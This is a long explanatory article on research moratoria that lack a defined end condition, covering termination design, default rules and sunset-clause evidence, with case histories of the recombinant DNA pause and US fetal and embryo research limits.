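# Research Moratoria Without a Defined End Condition

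## What a research moratorium is and how it can end

A research moratorium is a provisional suspension of a specified line of research. Scientists can adopt one among themselves, a funding agency can impose one by withholding money, and a legislature can write one into law. Over the past fifty years, people have suspended, or called for suspending, work on recombinant DNA, human embryos, dangerous viruses, inherited changes to the human genome, Indigenous plant medicine, dimming sunlight to cool the planet and, most recently, the most capable AI models. Some suspensions ended quickly and others lasted decades. How long they lasted depended largely on whether anyone said at the start when or how the work could resume.

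A moratorium differs from a ban in being provisional. The environmental-law scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, place it between consent and prohibition, because it may be followed by a ban, a return to the work, or a return under new controls. They consider some time limit essential to the concept, even if it is unwritten. A suspension can therefore be called temporary without anyone knowing how to end it.

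The word "moratorium" comes from the law of debt. Herzog and Parson trace it to the *praescripta moratoria* of Roman law, imperial edicts that allowed a debtor to pay late. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* in 1997 for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which was then considering human cloning. He noted that the Oxford English Dictionary still defined a moratorium only as a legal authorization for a debtor to postpone payment "for a certain time". The original moratorium therefore had a set length and left the debt owed, whereas research moratoria often have no set length.

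### Scope, actors and the end condition

Anyone who designs a moratorium has to settle three things, according to Herzog and Parson: its scope, its actors and its termination conditions.

A moratorium's scope is the set of activities it stops. Scope is hard to set because a moratorium meant to reduce a risk has to stop the dangerous work but still allow the experiments that would show how dangerous it is. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. All covered large-scale deployment. The strictest also covered the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few were worded so loosely that they could include computer models.

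The actors in a moratorium are the people who adopt it and the people it binds. These can be the same people, as when scientists agree to stop their own experiments, but then they usually have only moral pressure to enforce the agreement. A government or a funder can also use funding, licences and penalties. Who adopts a moratorium also affects how it can end, because scientists can lift their own agreement themselves but have to wait for a legislature to change a statute.

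Termination conditions (end conditions, for short) fix when, or in what circumstances, the suspension stops. They come in a few forms:

- A fixed term is a date or a length of time, such as "after ten years".
- A release condition is a state of affairs. An example from Herzog and Parson would lift a climate-engineering moratorium if global warming exceeded 2.5 degrees Celsius.
- A decision procedure names who decides and how, for example by majority vote of the participants at their annual meeting.
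- A mixture combines these. Under the moratorium on mining in Antarctica, a proposal to end it starts a further five-year delay, which gives governments time to negotiate rules for mining first.

A fixed term is easy to check, but the date may have little to do with the reason for stopping. A release condition follows the reason much more closely, but somebody has to judge whether it holds, so it is incomplete without a decision procedure. A decision procedure alone establishes who may lift the suspension but leaves them free to keep it for reasons that nobody had in mind at the start. Even careful drafting has limits. Herzog and Parson point out that an end condition may work as a guideline or a shared expectation, because its force depends on the people who will be in charge when the time comes.

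### Four ways of having no end

A moratorium can be open-ended because nobody states what would end it. The US committee that reviewed gene-therapy experiments declared that it would not "at present" consider proposals for inherited genetic changes, and it gave no other end condition. Cook-Deegan liked the phrase because it allowed the committee to reopen the matter if someone brought a good enough case.

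Some proposals set an end condition that is too vague to test. The ETC Group, an advocacy organisation opposed to climate engineering, called for a strict prohibition of deployment at least until "proper governance mechanisms" were in place. Reasonable people could disagree indefinitely about which mechanisms are proper. Herzog and Parson place this proposal on the border between a moratorium and a full prohibition, and note that the group used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably.

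A moratorium's end condition can also be clear but depend on a body that does not exist or will not act. US regulations barred federal money for research on in vitro fertilization unless an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it, and the board ceased to operate in 1980. Cook-Deegan describes the result as a de facto moratorium, which arose without anyone having to decide to suspend research because the government failed to set up a reviewer that its own rules required.

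The remaining route is a fixed term that the responsible body always renews. In 1995 Congress moved its limits on funding for fetal and embryo research into the annual spending bills, where they expire every year unless legislators put them back. Such limits can last as long as any ban, even though on paper they have a model end condition, with a date, a decision-maker and a vote. Unlike in the case of the missing board, the people affected get a new chance to object each year. Cook-Deegan expected this to produce "more or less" continual fighting.

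### Why the purpose matters

Herzog and Parson studied twelve moratoria that had been in force, seven in diplomacy and five in science and technology, and sorted them by their adopters' purpose. They found three purposes, each suited to a different kind of ending.

A risk-management moratorium suspends an activity whose dangers may be serious and are poorly understood, to allow time to assess the dangers and develop controls. It should end through a release condition tied to that work, and the condition has to be strict enough for outsiders to believe that a real assessment took place. Researchers often support such a suspension, some because they share the worry and some because a voluntary pause may head off heavier rules from outside. That creates a temptation to end it early. In the recombinant DNA case, as Herzog and Parson read it, assessment moved quickly and was followed by conservative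 guidelines that regulators could later relax. In research on enhanced viruses, by contrast, critics thought the first controls were too permissive, and outside opposition grew as a result.

A principled-conflict moratorium arises where some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so evidence of safety does not answer their objection. They would usually prefer a ban but lack the support for one, so they accept a moratorium and hope to keep it or tighten it later. They want a broad scope and a difficult exit, while supporters of the research want the reverse, so no end condition satisfies both. In the dispute over commercial whaling, for example, the Scientific Committee repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risk of extinction. Opponents responded by criticising its methods or doubting that anyone could enforce the catch limits, and the conflict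 continued.

In a bargaining moratorium, the parties understand their interests fairly well and suspend certain tempting moves while they negotiate. For example, seven countries had claimed territory in Antarctica, some of it overlapping, and freezing the claims removed the incentive to build a base just to strengthen one. This kind of moratorium should end with an agreement, so it needs to last long enough for the parties to reach one. It may do little harm if it lasts far longer. The Antarctic claims have stayed frozen for decades while the quarrel over them has faded. This is about the best argument available for an open end, but nobody in that dispute urgently needed the suspended activity.

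Only a slim majority of the twelve moratoria fit cleanly into just one of these types, and Herzog and Parson found only one case of pure principled conflict, the de facto moratorium on fetal research. They attribute this to politics, because opponents who settle for a moratorium have generally had to recruit allies who worry about risk. Such a coalition can agree to stop the work without agreeing on what would be good enough to restart it, which probably explains some vague end conditions. They chose recent, prominent and well-documented moratoria, so the twelve cases cannot be used to estimate how common each type is or how often a proposed moratorium never comes into force.

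Cook-Deegan wrote that in some cases "moratorium" means "a ban I don't want to call a ban", with a deliberately misleading suggestion that it is temporary. His main example was the congressional language on fetal and embryo research, which was temporary because the laws that authorise and fund the National Institutes of Health are temporary. He believed that Congress intended a permanent ban on federal funding and knew that privately funded research would continue. Others might dispute his judgement of what legislators wanted, but it explains why the text of a moratorium is weak evidence of how long it will last. The expiry date can simply reflect the term of the statute that contains it.

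### The default rule

Every moratorium also has a default, stated or not, that determines whether it continues or lapses if nobody acts. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. A temporary law expires unless the legislature renews it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Because passing any law takes time and effort, this difference can matter a great deal. During a debate in the first US Congress on whether a law imposing import duties should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

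Suppose three parties must all agree before anything changes, and in any given year each agrees with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance that all three agree in the same year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

If the moratorium continues by default, it ends in the first year in which all three parties agree to lift it. The chance of that is 0.125 each year, so the moratorium lasts 1/0.125, or 8, years on average. If it instead lapses at the end of each year unless all three renew it, the yearly chance of lapsing is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and it lasts 1/0.875, or about 1.1, years on average. The parties and their odds are the same in both versions, but about a quarter of the moratoria that continue by default would still be in force after ten years, while only one in eight of those that need renewal would survive the first renewal and one in 64 the second.

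The gap comes from the number of parties with a veto. If a single party decided, both versions would last two years on average. With five parties, the averages would be 32 years and just over one. A similar difference appears in Cook-Deegan's comparison of the rules on inherited genetic changes in the 1990s. The American review committee could have reopened the question by announcing a new policy. In Germany, where making such changes was a crime, parliament would have had to amend a statute.

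The example leaves out most of politics. Votes are not independent, since everyone learns of the same accident or reassuring experiment at once. The odds are not fixed either. A party that objects on principle may have zero probability of ever agreeing to lift the suspension, which would make the average wait infinite. Parties that agreed to a moratorium last year are also more than 50% likely to renew it this year. And a legislature can add a renewal to a bill that it has to pass anyway, as happened with embryo research, so the nominal default has little effect.

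The length of the term matters separately from the default. If the same three parties have a ten-year term that nobody can cut short, with lapse as the default, the moratorium lasts an average of 10/0.875, or about 11.4 years. That is longer than the 8 years for the moratorium with no term. Making lapse the default therefore does not guarantee a short suspension.

A release condition must also specify what happens if nobody acts once it is met. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes two versions of a law that lapses unless an evaluation finds it effective. In one, a favourable evaluation only permits the legislature to renew the law, which still lapses if legislators do nothing. In the other, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. Similarly, a moratorium that lasts "until the work is shown to be safe" doesn't specify whether the suspension ends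 automatically after that finding or somebody must still vote to end it. With the three vetoes in play, requiring a vote could mean that the suspension takes years rather than weeks to end.

### For and against naming an end

The main argument for leaving the end open is that a deadline can arrive before researchers have learned enough. If the moratorium then lapses, risky work resumes with no better information than before. If officials rush to decide before the deadline, they may adopt rules that they would have rejected with another year of evidence. Herzog and Parson share this concern about climate engineering, where each round of experiments would raise new questions and no single result would settle the matter. They warn against "an artificially rapid timetable", but they propose a renewable initial term of perhaps ten years, with the exact requirements for ending it left somewhat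 loose on purpose. Their concern is a reason to avoid short deadlines and premature precision, but a much weaker reason to have a moratorium with no term and no review.

Accountability, however, is a reason to give a moratorium a fixed term. Alexander Hamilton used this argument to defend the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He said legislators would have to debate the need for an army at least every two years and vote on it in front of their constituents. A fixed term on a research moratorium would similarly oblige someone to explain in public why the work is still suspended. Gersen finds Hamilton's reasoning plausible but by no means obviously correct, because legislators may pass temporary measures more easily and look at them less closely when they come up for renewal.

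Stating how a moratorium will end may also make people more willing to join. Someone who doubts the need for it gives up less if it has a limit, and keeps a second chance to object. Lawyers have long made the same argument about sunset clauses, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and there is some evidence for it in that setting. Underhill and Ayres report a study by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills, drawn at random from those introduced in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that the sunset clause itself raised a bill's chance of passage by roughly 60%, but they cannot show why.

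Underhill and Ayres then tested the idea directly. They gave each of 1,639 US adults a proposed law to read, on drug overdoses or on the health of Medicaid patients, and randomly varied whether it sounded liberal, conservative or neutral. The law had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Overall, the clauses did not raise support. Liberals were somewhat more supportive of conservative laws that had a sunset clause, but conservatives were not more supportive of liberal laws that had one. The two studies are compatible, since legislators trade clauses for votes and survey respondents do not, but the experiment is the cleaner test of whether a time limit changes minds. An end date may also reduce support among those who most want the measure, because it shortens the benefit they expect. Anyone negotiating a moratorium would have to weigh that loss against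 any support the date gains.

### Do sunset clauses work?

Expiry dates have a poor record once enacted. From 1976, about three dozen US states passed laws that required agencies to justify their existence periodically or close. According to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite, twelve states had dropped these reviews by 1990, giving reasons that included the time and money the reviews took, heavy lobbying and the small number of agencies that closed. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) reports that earlier research found no gain in efficiency and that legislatures renewed agencies out of the same inertia the laws were supposed to overcome.

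Quandt and Jones reach a very different result. They estimate that sunset provisions raised state output per person by 59.8%. When they compared each state with a weighted blend of others, the finding held up only for Tennessee, at about $3,000 per person. Quandt's summary of the project, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reports an average gain of about 27% within ten years, which becomes meaningfully smaller when badly matched states are dropped. It is very hard to believe that a review clause made any state even a quarter richer. The summary's advice on design is more plausible. Expiry has to be a credible threat, and renewal has to require an active vote, or the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

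Emergency laws are a closer parallel to a moratorium, since governments adopt both under pressure and promise that both will be temporary. In *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) examined sunset clauses in terrorism and COVID-19 legislation. They found that the clauses often failed to keep measures temporary or to prompt serious scrutiny, and that renewal debates could be short and poorly attended. Lord Norton warns in the foreword that legislators who know a review is coming may examine a law less closely when they first pass it. Molloy and colleagues propose clear drafting and a substantive review, such as a report to the legislature by an independent reviewer.

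One counterexample is the ten-year US ban on certain assault weapons, enacted in 1994, which lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. Another is Australia's ten-year limit on nearly all its regulations. Molloy and colleagues note that a review of that system found it effective overall. Still, a survey of international experience by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that such clauses had only limited effects on regulatory burdens and that there was little evidence on how the different kinds perform.

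It is uncertain how far these findings apply to research moratoria, because the studies deal with agencies, emergency powers and ordinary statutes. An agency facing a sunset review has staff and clients who want it to survive, which explains some of the inertia. Scientists whose work is suspended want the moratorium to expire, so it might lapse more easily. That depends on who opposes them, and the yearly limits on embryo research had determined defenders in Congress.

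## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976: a pause that ended with new rules

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s the usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a gene for antibiotic resistance, or a piece of a tumour virus, could leave the laboratory inside *E. coli* and spread.

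The moratorium grew out of a student project. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to splice a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Cook-Deegan recounts that Robert Pollack, an instructor on a course she was taking, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made gene splicing work in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on the hazards, and Berg became its chairman.

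### The letter of July 1974

The committee published its recommendations in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee's members in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The first was constructing new plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance they lacked, or new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For ordinary animal DNA, the committee asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully.

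The signatories asked scientists to hold off until either someone had "better evaluated" the hazards or there were adequate methods for preventing the molecules from spreading. At the end of the letter, they asked more loosely for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". They set no date and named no one to judge when the condition had been met. On its own, this condition was hardly more precise than the demand for "proper governance mechanisms" in climate engineering.

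Two further requests made up for much of the vagueness. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules and write guidelines for researchers. They set no end date for the pause, but they also asked for an international meeting early in the coming year, where ending it could be discussed.

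The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

### Asilomar and the grading of experiments

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most were molecular biologists, and about 60 came from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, who was there, recalls that scientists queued at the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they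 had just heard of. He says the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but the participants were mostly excited about doing the work.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants agreed most of the work should proceed, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They combined physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, with biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids unable to survive or spread outside the laboratory. They sorted experiments into four levels of containment and agreed that nobody should yet attempt the rest.

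| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes, if neither is dangerous | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
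| Moderate risk | Putting animal-virus DNA, or random fragments of DNA from mammals and birds, into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened hosts for most of this work |
| High risk | Work that could create a severe hazard, including some with disease-causing organisms | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested hosts |
| Still deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | None yet adequate |

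Grading replaced a single yes-or-no decision with many smaller ones. Work with animal viruses, which the 1974 signatories had put off entirely, could resume under moderate containment, while toxin genes stayed off limits. An experiment could also move down a level later, for example once a researcher had fully characterised a cloned fragment of mammalian DNA. The participants wanted standards to start high and change as methods improved and risks were reassessed.

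On a strict reading, the scientists had met neither half of their condition for ending the pause. Berg and colleagues conceded that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate and that they knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab. The weakened strains were still under development. The participants ended most of the pause because they had a credible plan for containment, over strong opposition from a minority. Herzog and Parson cite Berg's recollection that some scientists and public officials were certain that lifting the moratorium was a blunder. The objectors had a fair point about the evidence, but much of the riskier work still had to wait for the weakened strains.

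### From voluntary rules to federal guidelines

NIH had already set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that the signatories wanted. Its members met on 27 February 1975, the day the Asilomar conference ended, and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The general pause had lasted seven months.

Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months. On 23 June 1976 the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, released guidelines that replaced the Asilomar recommendations and were stricter, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and NIH (1976) expected other laboratories to adopt them. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of researchers they funded. The guidelines never became law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money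 (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Most private biotechnology firms also followed them, hoping to avoid the tighter limits that members of Congress were proposing.

Fredrickson issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental impact statement because he thought it most urgent to let research proceed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Herzog and Parson write that NIH officials also hurried because they feared that support for the voluntary Asilomar rules would erode, and that they chose guidelines over binding regulations partly because guidelines were quicker to issue and easier to change. The unstated default of a voluntary pause is that people gradually stop complying if nobody acts.

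Relaxing the guidelines took longer than writing them. NIH began revising them within months, as evidence grew that the Asilomar participants and the advisory committee had overestimated the risks, but the first major revision came only in December 1978. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes a telegram reading "Habemus regimen recombinatum," supposedly from the Vatican, that reached the health secretary's office that month as a joke about the long wait.

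### Why scientists could meet this end condition

Scientists could test the hazard by measuring whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory or passed its plasmid to other bacteria. Researchers at the University of Washington later produced safety data of this kind for NIH's reviewers. The results could change minds because the organisers had framed the dispute as one about infection and escape.

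Usable containment methods also existed. Many of the precautions came from laboratories that already handled highly infectious germs. Weakened hosts were newer, but researchers were already building them and expected results soon.

The people who had agreed to pause also ran the process for ending it. Three of the five organisers of Asilomar, including Berg as chairman, had signed the 1974 letter. They wanted to get back to work, so they had good reason to hold the promised meeting on time, and no legislature or rival agency could veto the result. The field was also so small that everyone was easy to reach. Lawyers at the meeting added some outside pressure by warning that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists were not careful.

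A strong wish to resume does not guarantee a sound decision, but it made the suspension unlikely to last for years through neglect, even though the condition for lifting it was loosely defined.

### Cambridge starts its own moratorium

Less sympathetic people did step in when Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A local weekly newspaper ran an exposé, and the city council held its first public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. At the second hearing, on 7 July, councillors voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest grades of physical containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. They also created a review board.

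Unlike the Berg letter, the council's moratorium had a fixed term, but in practice it lasted as long as the review did. The council lifted it in February 1977, about seven months after imposing it, once the board had reported.

In an August letter to the council, the city manager explained that he had rejected some people's advice to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with neutral citizens (City of Cambridge, 1976). He left both camps off the board. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead safely under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's. The council unanimously adopted nearly all their recommendations, with even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, whom the paper called "irascible in defeat", voting yes.

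The Cambridge City Council's ordinance added local requirements, such as a manual of procedures at every institution doing the work. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still includes a city biosafety committee, decades after the moratorium ended. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's later biotechnology boom. That may give the debate too much credit, but the industry did grow under local oversight.

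### The insulin gene at San Francisco

The new rules put a different strain on researchers who were racing each other. In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), that made cloning genes much easier, but nobody was allowed to use it until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, heard about the approval secondhand, by telephone, and began work, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were different.

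He learned the truth at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. But his group kept working with the clones until at least early March, when he confirmed that he had the gene, the first anyone had cloned from a mammal. On 19 March he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April, and his laboratory heads announced the result in May without mentioning the breach. A reporter for *Science* exposed it in September.

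The breach posed no real danger. By May, tests had shown that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. The unfairness to competitors was more serious. Teams at Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were pursuing the same gene. Because the advisory committee met only quarterly and even a short delay could decide the race, a team that obeyed the rules could lose to one that broke them.

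This became a legal question when UCSF and the drug company Eli Lilly fought over the insulin patent in the 1990s. A federal district judge found that UCSF's published data had come from the uncertified plasmid, although the university had told the patent office otherwise. The judge held the patent unenforceable and said nobody could know whether the university would have filed first if its researchers had followed the rules. The university had appealed the ruling when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997.

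Enforcement was also uneven. The investigations of the UCSF breach ended in "no further action". Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly called the hazards "imaginary", fell under suspicion because NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. He lost the use of his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators found he had complied all along.

Cook-Deegan thinks that if the UCSF story had come out in the spring of 1977, it might have pushed Congress towards stricter legislation. Members introduced sixteen bills over several years, but none passed. He also doubts that scientists would have respected heavier rules. He compares them to racing drivers, who would "hold position for a few laps under the caution flag" but probably not accept a permanent speed limit.

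### Judges in their own case

Critics have long objected that the scientists chose a question that suited them. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaigning site GMWatch (2025), noted that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and concentrated on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends". *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) also reports that the agenda left out deliberate misuse of biotechnology to cause harm.

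The pause could end so quickly partly because it dealt with laboratory hazards, and experiments could test those, for example by checking whether a bacterium survives in a drain. It left out questions that experiments cannot answer, such as whether anyone should redesign human heredity. Those questions soon came back. In 1980 the general secretaries of three major American religious bodies wrote to President Carter that no government agency was adequately addressing the fundamental ethical issues. NIH's committee, which had started with laboratory hazards, later had to take a position on inherited changes to human DNA.

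The other complaint is about self-interest. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) quotes David Baltimore, who signed the letter and in 1974 described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that he expected to be too restrictive. Two others who signed it, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, applied for a patent on recombinant DNA technology the same year. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation of this kind may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has created distrust in the long run.

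Defenders answer that the experts were the people who knew enough to write good rules. Smyth and Pavlovich, in *Innovation and biotechnology*, credit the gathering of leading researchers with producing guidelines based on the most accurate science available. Herzog and Parson report that millions of experiments have led to no hazardous incident. But this safety record does not show that the decision was well made, since the participants could not have known in 1975 how low the risks would prove.

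The Cambridge review is better evidence for the defence. A board with no members from either camp spent a hundred hours on the matter and reached almost the same conclusions as NIH. The board could draw on nearly two more years of research, and it relied on witnesses for its facts. Still, its verdict makes it hard to believe that self-interest had badly distorted the scientists' view of laboratory safety. The complaint about the agenda is stronger, because nobody in Cambridge or at NIH was answering the questions the organisers had left out.

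### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025, including social scientists, artists, officials and 60 younger participants. This time the agenda included biological weapons, synthetic cells and the use of AI in biology. Luis Campos, a historian and one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

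Despite the wider guest list, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement rejecting the event as a closed-door meeting of screened participants who stood to gain from the technology. They wanted governments to do the regulating, through bodies with real political authority and financial independence.

The 2025 participants produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only about a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the earlier consensus. In 1975 scientists promised to limit their own conduct, and NIH could turn that promise into rules, whereas in 2025 they asked other people to act and bound nobody. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Berg and his co-signers also made requests, and NIH acted on them. But they were holding back their own experiments when they made those requests, which gave everyone involved a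 reason to hurry.

Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thinks it was right to leave the matter to experts in 1975, when very few people did this work. He no longer thinks researchers alone should decide, and he finds it hard to imagine repeating the meeting now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who attended in 2025, had recently joined a call for a moratorium on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade immune defences. Because such organisms are still theoretical, scientists would give up less today by agreeing not to make them than Berg's colleagues gave up in 1974. But without a mirror organism to test, it would be much harder to show that a condition like Berg's for lifting the moratorium had been met.

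## Fetal and embryo research in the United States: a suspension that continued after its review board closed

Congress adopted its own moratorium in July 1974, the month of the Berg letter. The press had reported that Scandinavian researchers were using tissue from fetuses after induced abortions, and then that NIH was also supporting some fetal research. Eunice Kennedy Shriver helped organise street protests in Washington, while her brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, was championing a bill to create a national commission on research with human subjects. The resulting law, as Cook-Deegan recounts, set up the commission and barred federally supported research on a living fetus, before or after an induced abortion, unless the purpose was to help that fetus survive.

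The bar applied until the commission had made its recommendations to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, and the commission's report on the fetus was due four months after it started work. This condition for ending the moratorium was much easier to check than Berg's because it required only that the commission deliver a report, regardless of how the report was received.

Michael Yesley, the commission's executive director, later recalled that many critics expected its report to be a whitewash, while many scientists feared that the commission would shut down valuable work. But once the members looked at the research under way, they found that they agreed on much. They decided that researchers must treat a fetus the same way whether the mother planned to have an abortion or carry it to term, so a scientist could not defend a dangerous experiment by saying that the fetus was going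 to die anyway. Research had to either be intended to benefit the fetus or pose no more than "minimal" risk.

The commission delivered its recommendations in 1975, which met the condition, and the department wrote most of them into its regulations on human subjects. Most fetal research could continue. People who disagreed about abortion had agreed on rules for research without settling the moral status of the fetus, partly by referring the hardest cases to a new review board.

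### How the board disappeared

The commission recognised that fixed rules would not fit every case. It wanted a national body to consider research on in vitro fertilization (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body) and grant exceptions for studies that posed more than minimal risk to fetuses or children. The regulations called for "one or more" such boards, and the department set up one, the Ethics Advisory Board, which operated from 1977 to 1980.

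The arrangement worked at first. The board approved some studies of fetoscopy, in which a doctor views a fetus in the womb through a thin instrument. These studies needed special permission because of the risk. The board then reviewed IVF research, found some of it acceptable and recommended changing the regulations to accommodate it. No Secretary accepted the recommendation, and the department never proposed the change as a formal rule, so IVF research still could not get federal money unless the board had reviewed it.

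Meanwhile, Congress had created a President's Commission to study ethical problems in medicine and research. Officials diverted the board's budget to the commission, which could write reports but did not take over the board's job of reviewing individual experiments. After the board closed in 1980, there was no one to carry out the review still required for federal funding of IVF research, or of fetal research that posed more than minimal risk and was not meant to help the fetus.

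A Secretary could have ended the deadlock by appointing a new board. Cook-Deegan writes that Secretaries who declined to act on fetal research over the years usually did so to spare the President a controversy. Leaving the board empty suited them because opponents of the research got what they wanted and supporters had no decision to attack. Cook-Deegan calls the result a de facto moratorium in one passage, and in another says that people often used that term but "it was a ban". The first description fits the regulations, which still promised a review, but researchers who applied for money would have found the second more accurate.

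The rules also had a gap that nobody tested. They covered IVF but defined a fetus as the product of conception from implantation onwards, which left out an embryo in a dish. Someone could perhaps have created an embryo with private money and then studied it with a federal grant.

Politicians tried several times to replace the lost review process. The President's Commission pointed out the problem with a de facto moratorium before closing in 1983. In 1985 Congress established a small bioethics committee, whose tasks included reviewing the minimal-risk standard. The same law imposed a new moratorium on research on living fetuses outside the womb, unless the work would improve their chances of survival or add no risk of suffering, injury or death. The committee operated for eight months and never got to its assigned tasks. Congress withdrew its funding in 1989, but the moratorium continued,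 making it the second suspension in a decade to outlast the body whose advice was supposed to help end it.

Otis Bowen, Secretary of Health and Human Services under President Reagan, came closest to replacing the board. After a House hearing on infertility research, he decided to charter a new Ethics Advisory Board, but he left office just before he was to sign the charter. In 1993, thirteen years after the original board closed, a new law let the research go forward without one.

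### Ten questions about fetal tissue

In 1988 NIH asked for approval to fund experiments that would transplant fetal tissue into adults with Parkinson's disease. Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended the funding until an expert panel had reported to NIH on ten questions. Some were scientific, such as whether animal studies were far enough along to justify trials in people. The most contentious concerned abortion, including whether the prospect of donating tissue might encourage women to have abortions.

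The panel concluded that it was acceptable for the government to fund the research if a woman's decision to have an abortion was kept separate from any decision to donate tissue. The NIH director's advisory committee accepted the panel's recommendations, but the Secretary, by then Louis Sullivan, rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions, and the funding pause continued.

Windom's condition, like the one in the 1974 statute, suspended research until a group of experts had reported, and both groups did report. But Congress had written the earlier condition into law, so the Secretary could not keep the bar in place just because he disliked the commission's advice. In 1988 the department suspended its own spending, and its head could extend the pause for a new reason once the first no longer applied.

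The pause ended because an election gave supporters of the research control of both the White House and Congress, not because a scientific discovery had answered the objections to using tissue from abortions. President Clinton ordered the pause lifted in January 1993, within days of taking office, and urged Congress to remove the statutory limits on fetal research as well. Congress did so in that year's law reauthorising NIH, which also removed the requirement for review by the defunct board.

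### A one-year ban that Congress keeps renewing

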